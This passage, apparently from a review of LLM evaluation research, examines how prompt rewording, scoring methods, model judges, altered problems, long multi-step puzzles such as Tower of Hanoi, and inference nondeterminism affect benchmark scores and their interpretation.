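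GPT-5's losses are also oddly uniform. Ten of the twelve perturbations other than padding lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, even though they range from a new persona to extra spaces around punctuation. Padding left its score almost unchanged. One run per condition isn't enough to rule out some difference between batches of runs that had nothing to do with the wording.

Combined perturbations lowered accuracy more than single ones. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45%, and the size of the drop depended on which perturbation was applied first.

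### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

A lower score after rewording can mean that the model reasoned worse, or that it gave the right answer in a form the scoring method missed. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from correct answers that the scoring method missed. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the request for an answer.

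The models were scored in two ways. The older method compared the probabilities of the options on multiple-choice questions and used fixed matching rules on most other questions. In the newer method, the model wrote its answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked whether it meant the same as the correct one.

On the ARC science questions, the older method gave Gemma-2 9B scores from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The gain was smaller on GPQA's Diamond set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50. These correlations are coarse because, with only four models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

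On MATH, a set of competition problems, good matching rules worked about as well as a judge. The program could recognize that two differently written expressions were equal, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method. The problem is therefore crude matching rules more than automatic scoring in general. *State of What Art?* used exact string matching for BIG-bench, which could have caused some of the instability it found.

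On multiple-choice questions, however, the two methods differ in more than the grader. The older method reads the model's probabilities without letting it write anything, while the newer one lets it write freely, which may account for some of the added stability.

Brittlebench's data contain signs of the same problem. When prompts included solved examples, padding with quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Most of these benchmarks have four options per question, so a model that reasoned badly but still gave answers should score near the 25% or so expected from guessing. The much lower score suggests that many outputs had no readable answer.

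On HumanEval, changing words in the prompts reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the broken words into their code, for example by writing "numbe r" as a variable name, so the programs could not run. This is a failure for anyone who needs working code, but it tells us little about the model's reasoning.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the main results, typos, deleted words and runs of extra spaces lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. In a separate analysis that left out every question for which the program could not extract an answer, the same three changes lowered its score by 2.8 points without chain of thought. Unreadable answers may explain part of the difference, and so may the weighting, because the second analysis pooled all the questions instead of weighting the benchmarks equally.

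The two papers' findings on paraphrasing differ less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues found stable averages when they reworded instructions, and Romanou and colleagues found small losses for most models when GPT-4o reworded questions. The largest losses in Brittlebench came from damaged words and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

### Stable averages and changing answers

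Even with better scoring, some answers still change with the template. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. All 12 answers got the same mark on 73% of the questions, while on the other 27% the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Gemma-2 had mixed results on 14% of the ARC questions, but its average score hardly changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, as with model B in the grid above.

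Using twelve templates also gives a model many chances to make a mistake. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly under each template would make at least one mistake 46% of the time. A mixed result on 27% of questions is therefore compatible with a low rate of change from one template to the next, and such percentages mean little without the number of templates.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested rewording on a larger scale. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and the researchers ran 34 models from 2024 or earlier on all the versions. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. A changed answer doesn't always affect the score, because a model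 can switch between two wrong options. But most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, which might mean they had seen the originals in training.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79). Among smaller models the relationship was negative (−0.51), and some of the worst were extremely consistent. The score table suggests that some of these always chose the same option number, because four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, to two decimal places. A model that always chooses the same option number never changes its answer, so including such models lowers the average amount of change.

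Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable, while Romanou and colleagues found that one perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. These findings are compatible because the two papers measured stability differently. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Their 34 models form 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 allows about 28 pairs to change order. The 63% figure counts any change, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores.

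How much the model ranking changed in Brittlebench depended on the type of edit. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks gave average rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 with the original order, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.88 and 0.91. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, so these milder edits typically moved only a few closely matched models.

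### How reliable model judges are

Using a language model as the judge shifts part of the problem to the judge, whose verdicts may also depend on how its instructions are worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) test this in *JudgeSense*, partly in reply to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 models the same items under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and checked whether the verdicts matched.

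Judges can also change their verdicts when nothing changes, so the researchers repeated each instruction and subtracted one kind of agreement from the other:

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

A Claude Haiku model judging factual accuracy gave the same verdict in 100% of repeated runs and 95.6% of runs with reworded prompts, a drop of 4.4 points. Averaged over the judges, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. More than half of the coherence drop came from the five-point scale, since the drop shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low.

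Seven of the 25 judges came from one company and probably share weaknesses. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show an effect larger than 2 points only for factual accuracy and coherence. Their sample has no OpenAI models, and no independent raters confirmed that the paired instructions call for the same judgment.

Noise can also hide sensitivity to wording. When the researchers ran Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from −20.6 to −12.4 points. They therefore do not interpret results from judges with self-agreement below 90%.

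*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. Each model compared each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. Rewording the instruction changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, though this test covered only ten questions. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so judges should be more consistent when one response is clearly worse.

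These results weaken the case for model judges less than they might seem to. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the tested model's answer matched it, which is easier than rating coherence or checking a fact from memory. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on the ARC questions, and the human markers largely agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's instruction the same for all 12 templates, so a judge sensitive to the wording of its instruction would not have made the tested models look less stable. That sensitivity could still make scores from two laboratories hard to compare if their judges use different instructions.

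### Reasoning and realistic errors

Romanou and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost when questions contained typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Without chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.38 points.

The small protection from chain of thought may come from higher accuracy alone. The perturbations raised the model's error rate by about a third in both cases, from 8.0% to 10.8% without chain of thought and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it. GPT-5, acting as judge, also rated the reasoning about two points lower out of 100 when the question was perturbed, which suggests that the perturbations affected the reasoning itself.

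*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger loss for an older model, GPT-4o. Chain of thought raised its accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but typos that swapped letters lowered it to 70%. On the paper's other three benchmarks, chain of thought gave no consistent advantage.

Neither result covers a current reasoning model at full effort. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so their figures are weak evidence of how it performs when it reasons at length. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* comes closer, testing GPT-5.4 both without reasoning and at high effort. That test also used 100 items per benchmark. At 90% accuracy, a score from 100 items has a standard error of 3 points, so a test this size could easily miss a loss like Claude's.

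How heavily the text is altered also matters. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such changes, reports an average loss on the ARC questions of 2.3 points from realistic typos, 1.9 from repeated letters and 0.3 from extra spaces. Brittlebench's much heavier typos lowered its eight models' scores by between 4.3 and 9.3 points across its six benchmarks. The models and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that results from heavy typos overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors.

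*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) proposes testing each kind of change at several levels of severity. A tester can then see whether a model fails after a few typos or only when the text is barely readable.

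## Experiments that change the problem itself

A model that still answers correctly when a problem is reworded may fail when the problem itself changes. Researchers test this with matched pairs of original and altered problems, but they have to separate brittleness from the effect of the alteration making the problem harder.

### Four ways to alter a problem

A word problem might read, "A stall sells 12 pens in the morning and 15 in the afternoon, at $2 each. How much money does it take in?" The answer is $54.

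| Change | Example | Correct answer | What a drop may reveal | How the new version may be harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 14 pens and 11 pens | $50 | Memory of the original item | Larger numbers need more careful arithmetic |
| Irrelevant clause | "Five of the pens are blue" | $54 | A habit of using every number | The solver must decide whether the clause matters |
| Altered rule | "Every third pen is free" | $36 | Use of the usual method where it no longer fits | The rule is unfamiliar and adds a step |
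| More steps | "The stall then pays $10 in rent. How much is left?" | $44 | A method that fails over longer chains | Every step is another chance to slip |

Of these changes, only adding an irrelevant clause is a meaning-preserving perturbation, because it does not change the correct answer. For the others, a tester needs to estimate how much accuracy should drop from added difficulty alone. If a model solves two-step problems 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets each step right about 95% of the time, so it should solve three-step problems about 85% of the time. If its accuracy falls to 60% instead, the extra step does not explain the whole drop.

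### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The score of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, fell by less than a point.

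GSM-Symbolic also added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered one small model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by about 17.

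A model making random errors would rarely answer exactly 185, so the error suggests that the model tends to use every number in the question. This works on most school problems, which seldom contain irrelevant numbers. Some of the drop may also come from ambiguity, since a person could read the clause as a hint that small kiwis don't count.

MATH-Perturb, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model recognizes that a familiar method no longer applies. They took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection and wrote two new versions of each, one that the original method could still solve and one changed just enough that it couldn't. On the second set, o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower than on the originals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 12.9 points lower. The researchers saw models apply the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. But the altered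 problems often require a harder method too, so the drop reflects both brittleness and added difficulty.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the evidence for newer ones is less direct. Newer models improved least on the General365 problems with misleading details, which suggests that distractors still cause errors in 2026.

### Altered rules

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the type of task the same but changed a condition that people normally assume, such as counting in base 10. Addition in base 9 follows the ordinary procedure except that a column carries over at nine instead of ten, so 36 + 47 is 84 instead of 83. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the work covered 11 such tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2.

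The models did substantially worse under the altered conditions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. They still mostly did better than chance. A model might fail because it misunderstood the new condition, so the researchers added a separate comprehension check. For base 9, the check could ask which number follows 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still lost accuracy on the tasks, so misunderstanding doesn't explain most of its drop.

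Lack of practice might explain why the models made more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. Someone who has added in base 10 for years will also make more mistakes in base 9. The gap is good evidence that these models' skills depended on familiar conditions, but a model that had only memorized sums would have done even worse, because it could only have given the base-10 answer to most base-9 problems.

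### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple published the best-known experiment on adding steps. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
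- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given layout.

A program checked every move. The team tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, a smaller model based on R1, and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near the same point, the models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limits.

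The non-reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek matched or beat the reasoning versions on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on the largest. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, even though the model only had to follow instructions. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that carry over to larger cases.

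Solution length poorly predicted which puzzles a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus doing most of the writing. One objection is that the solution to a large puzzle can exceed the maximum length of a model's answer, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Apple's original tests included puzzles of more than 12 disks.

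The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the 255 moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut long answers short by choice, as when one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long." A model that only stopped early would leave a short list of correct moves. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that solutions typically went wrong around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to stop.

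The objection to River Crossing is stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. The team has since dropped them, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, but points out that most models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models could evidently state the procedure, but this doesn't show that they could carry it out. They may also have memorized the program, since it is a standard exercise.

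To test whether random token choice causes the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick its most probable next token. R1 still collapsed, so they ruled out randomness as the main cause. But in Blocks World it failed at 4 blocks, whereas with the usual randomness it had lasted until 30. The puzzle size at which a model breaks down can therefore depend heavily on a sampling setting unrelated to the puzzle.

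### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To avoid long answers in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position already reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, trouble started at four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

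Results on River Crossing changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles are long but easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, over and over, until everyone is across.

Gemini also had little difficulty with the two-person boat, where most of the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. That failure was therefore a weakness of particular models and is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. The Tower of Hanoi result has held up better, since it recurred with a different model and with short answers.

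### How small errors add up

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, and it can also make a small error rate look like a sudden collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution if errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
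| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If small slips are the problem, catching them should restore performance. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without error. They used separate model calls for each move and collected votes until one answer led by a set margin.

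Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one. The majority of three independent votes is right 98% of the time if each vote is right 92% of the time. But if each vote is right only 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree with one another, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single vote.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found both situations. They put the solution strategy in the prompt, showed the model only the current position, and asked for one move. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few. This happened to o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each color and to GPT-5.2 with 15.

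These hard steps closely fit the definition of brittleness. The prompt gives the model a rule that is the same in every position, yet the model follows it in one position and regularly breaks it in another. Different models also had largely different hard steps, so the positions themselves are probably not difficult.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model look further ahead when votes disagreed. The model wrote out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and they counted what each sequence implied for the disputed move. With 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs using this method, while handling every move in isolation failed.

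### Accumulated noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain failures on long, repetitive tasks differently. They suppose that a model always gives a little weight to irrelevant parts of the text, that these small errors add up as the text gets longer, and that the output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. They found that the assumption of independent errors at a fixed rate fit their results poorly.

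Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate *r*, and the other, *q*, is roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For a task of length *c* and *q* = 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were also 63%, it would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accumulated noise keeps accuracy near perfect for longer than independent errors do, then makes it fall more steeply.

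Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. For Tower of Hanoi, they scrambled the labels on ten disks so that a memorized list of moves would be useless, and gave the model a rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, following the curve the formula predicted. They argue that this drop is not a failure of reasoning, since the model did not have to work out a solution.

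The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fit when they told the model to use a single method.

A good fit is limited evidence for the proposed cause, because other causes can produce similar curves. An experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers had the model rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that a label on each digit's place would help it keep track of the digits. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

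Accumulated noise can't explain the hard steps in Checker Jumping, because every step began with a fresh, short prompt. The two papers probably describe different problems that both get worse in long tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli agree with Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that models fail on long tasks even when given the procedure. They disagree about whether to call this a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues do, because they consider following a procedure reliably to be part of reasoning. On either view, the reasoning models of 2025 could not be relied on to carry out several hundred dependent steps in a single answer. The stronger claim that they can't generalize to larger problems at all is hard to reconcile with the 100-pair river crossings.

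### Larger puzzles and newer models

The same pattern appears in newer models at larger sizes. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, without tools, on nine kinds of puzzle at five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of its puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Kimi K2 Thinking failed to produce a complete, readable answer nearly half the time. Average performance fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. All six models predate the leading models of December 2026.

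GPT-5 Pro, the best model overall, did worse than other models on some puzzles. It was the only model to reliably solve the logic puzzles, in which the task is to find true and false values that satisfy a set of conditions, up to the sixth level. Yet it failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube, but it failed early on several other puzzles.

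Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following a real procedure would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop indicates pattern matching. But the table of disks and moves shows that a model can apply the right procedure with a constant 1% error rate per move and still drop from 73% success with five disks to 8% with eight. The study also records only whether a model passed or failed each level, so a single unlucky attempt can look like the limit of the model's ability.

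The Sudoku results need particular caution. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved the easiest level, and no model solved a harder one. Any answer that was not a string of 81 digits in the exact format required counted as a failure, so some of these scores may reflect the ability to copy and count more than logic.

### Disturbing the reasoning instead of the question

Researchers can also change the chain of thought while keeping the question the same. If a model depends on the logic of the steps, flawed steps should lead it to wrong answers.

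In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, on BIG-bench Hard. Their few-shot prompts had three worked examples per task, and they rewrote the reasoning in these examples so that it made no sense but still ended in the right answer. One date example reads, "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." On average, the nonsensical examples helped almost as much as valid ones, and both helped more than examples with answers alone.

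While preparing the prompts, the researchers found that the published examples for three tasks already contained mistakes. One arithmetic example read "(-61) * (-3) = 123", where the first number should have been −41. The original authors confirmed the errors. Earlier BIG-bench Hard scores therefore came partly from prompts with faulty logic that nobody had noticed from the results.

The most likely explanation is that worked examples mainly show a model what kind of response to write. Codex still had to reason about the new question, and the experiment did not disturb that reasoning. The averages also hide large differences between tasks, and a single model that predates reasoning models is a narrow basis for general conclusions.

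In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to GSM8K problems, sometimes with a planted error, and asked the models to finish them. One problem starts with 14 buttons and adds 42, and the altered solution gives the sum as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini continued from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the planted error, called it a typo and reached the correct answer.

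The table shows accuracy with intact and altered steps, using 100 problems for each kind of change.

| Model | Intact steps | Wrong calculation | Intact steps | Changed units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% | 97% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
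| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% | 99% | 96% |

Averaged over all 13 models, a wrong calculation lowered scores by 18 points and changed units lowered them by about 9. Larger models were mostly unaffected by the wrong calculation, which suggests that they check earlier steps or redo them. The drop from changed units is harder to interpret. The altered steps were still correct (240 minutes became 14,400 seconds, for example), and many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so a model that gave the right length of time in seconds could be marked wrong.

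Three other changes did little harm. A false claim about what the problem's author thinks lowered scores by 3 points on average, missing steps by 2, and irrelevant extra sentences by less than 1. The last result doesn't necessarily contradict GSM-Symbolic, where irrelevant clauses did damage, because the tests are not equivalent. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's printed example, the padded solution still contains the final answer, so the model only had to copy it.

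Faulty worked examples did little harm to Codex, but a faulty step in an unfinished solution badly misled small models. These results are compatible if models take the form of their response from the examples and the numbers from the unfinished solution.

### Explanations of brittleness

One explanation is that models have memorized test items. If so, accuracy should fall when the numbers change, even if the new numbers are no harder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly on GSM-Symbolic, which suggests that memorizing exact questions contributed little to its GSM8K score, though it may have contributed more to other models' scores. Changing the numbers tests memorization only indirectly, and audits of training data provide more direct evidence.

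Another explanation is that models learn shortcuts, relying on cues that usually lead to the right answer without the reasoning the question calls for. Changing the numbers won't expose a shortcut if the cue is still there. Adding an irrelevant clause or altering a rule can, and the wrong answers show which shortcut the model used. A model that answers 185 kiwis has subtracted every leftover number, and one that answers 83 to the base-9 sum has added in base 10.

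In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues proposed a broader explanation. Because language models learn by predicting text, they should be more accurate when the task is common in their training text and when the correct answer is likely text. McCoy and colleagues expected this to hold even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

One experiment used a simple cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when the original text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The procedure was the same in both cases, so neither extra steps nor a harder rule can explain the gap. Memorization of particular items can't easily explain it either, unless the model had seen many of the likely sentences in coded form.

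Shojaee and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so much worse on River Crossing than on Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than a few pairs are rare on the web. The rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because puzzles with 100 pairs are presumably rarer than puzzles with five, yet the model did better on them. The familiarity of the method may matter instead, and ferrying pairs back and forth is very familiar.

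The hard steps in Checker Jumping are also difficult to explain this way. Large models learn from broadly similar public text, so if rarity made certain positions hard, different models should fail on many of the same ones. Pushkin and Abbé found that they mostly don't, which suggests that accidents of each model's training also contribute to brittleness.

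## What repeated runs and error bars show

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so when its answer changes after a rewording, the rewording may not be the cause. Researchers measure this variation by running the same test many times. They also calculate how much a score could change if the test had used other questions of the same kind.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

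A language model gives each possible next token a score. A program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is:

probability of token *i* = exp(*y*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*y*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *y*ᵢ is the token's score. If the only two candidates score 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical prompts should get identical answers.

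Repeated runs often produce different text even when the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. When two tokens almost tie, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

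The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how busy it is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains that servers process many users' requests in one batch, and that the batch size affects the order. The company's engineers asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

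Long chains of thought give rounding errors more chances to change the answer. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of the AIME24 score was 9.15 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1.92 points for Llama-3.1 8B, which writes much shorter answers. In a 32-bit format, both were zero. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the reasoning model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

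### Two models that both score 90%

Suppose model A is always right on 90% of items and always wrong on the rest, while model B has a 90% chance of being right on each item. Both average 90%, but B is much less consistent across repeated runs.

Two measures distinguish solving an item at least once from solving it every time. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries at an item succeeds, averaged over the items. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries succeed.

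| Tries | A, all correct | A, at least one correct | B, all correct | B, at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 8 | 90% | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |

B is better if the user can reliably pick out the correct answer from several tries, and A is better if every answer has to be right. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports a pass@8 score of 21.0% for Llama-3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which counts a question as solved if at least one of eight tries is correct. It doesn't show how often the model would be right on all eight.

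If a tester runs an item *n* times and the model gets it right *c* times, the estimates for that item are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For an item with six correct answers in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends calculating these figures for each item before averaging. Taking the eighth power of model A's average would give 43% instead of its true pass^8 of 90%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that raising the average success rate to the power *k* never overestimates pass^k, and is exact only when the chance of success never varies.

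### Ten reruns of BIG-bench Hard tasks

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at temperature zero on four BIG-bench Hard tasks and four MMLU tasks. The table gives percentages for two of the models on the BIG-bench Hard tasks, with three solved examples in the prompt. "Right at least once" is pass@10 and "right every time" is pass^10. Ruin Names asks for the funniest small edit to the name of a band or film.

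| Model and task | Median accuracy | Right at least once | Right every time | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Navigate | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o, Logical Deduction | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o, Ruin Names | 90.8 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o, Geometric Shapes | 68.4 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 63.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Navigate | 79.0 | 84.4 | 71.6 | 84.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Logical Deduction | 75.0 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 74.8 |
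| Mixtral 8x7B, Ruin Names | 67.6 | 78.8 | 55.6 | 70.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Geometric Shapes | 27.8 | 54.4 | 8.8 | 12.0 |

GPT-4o was very consistent across runs on Navigate and Logical Deduction, but on Geometric Shapes it was right on some runs and wrong on others for 29% of the items. For Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, the figure was 46%.

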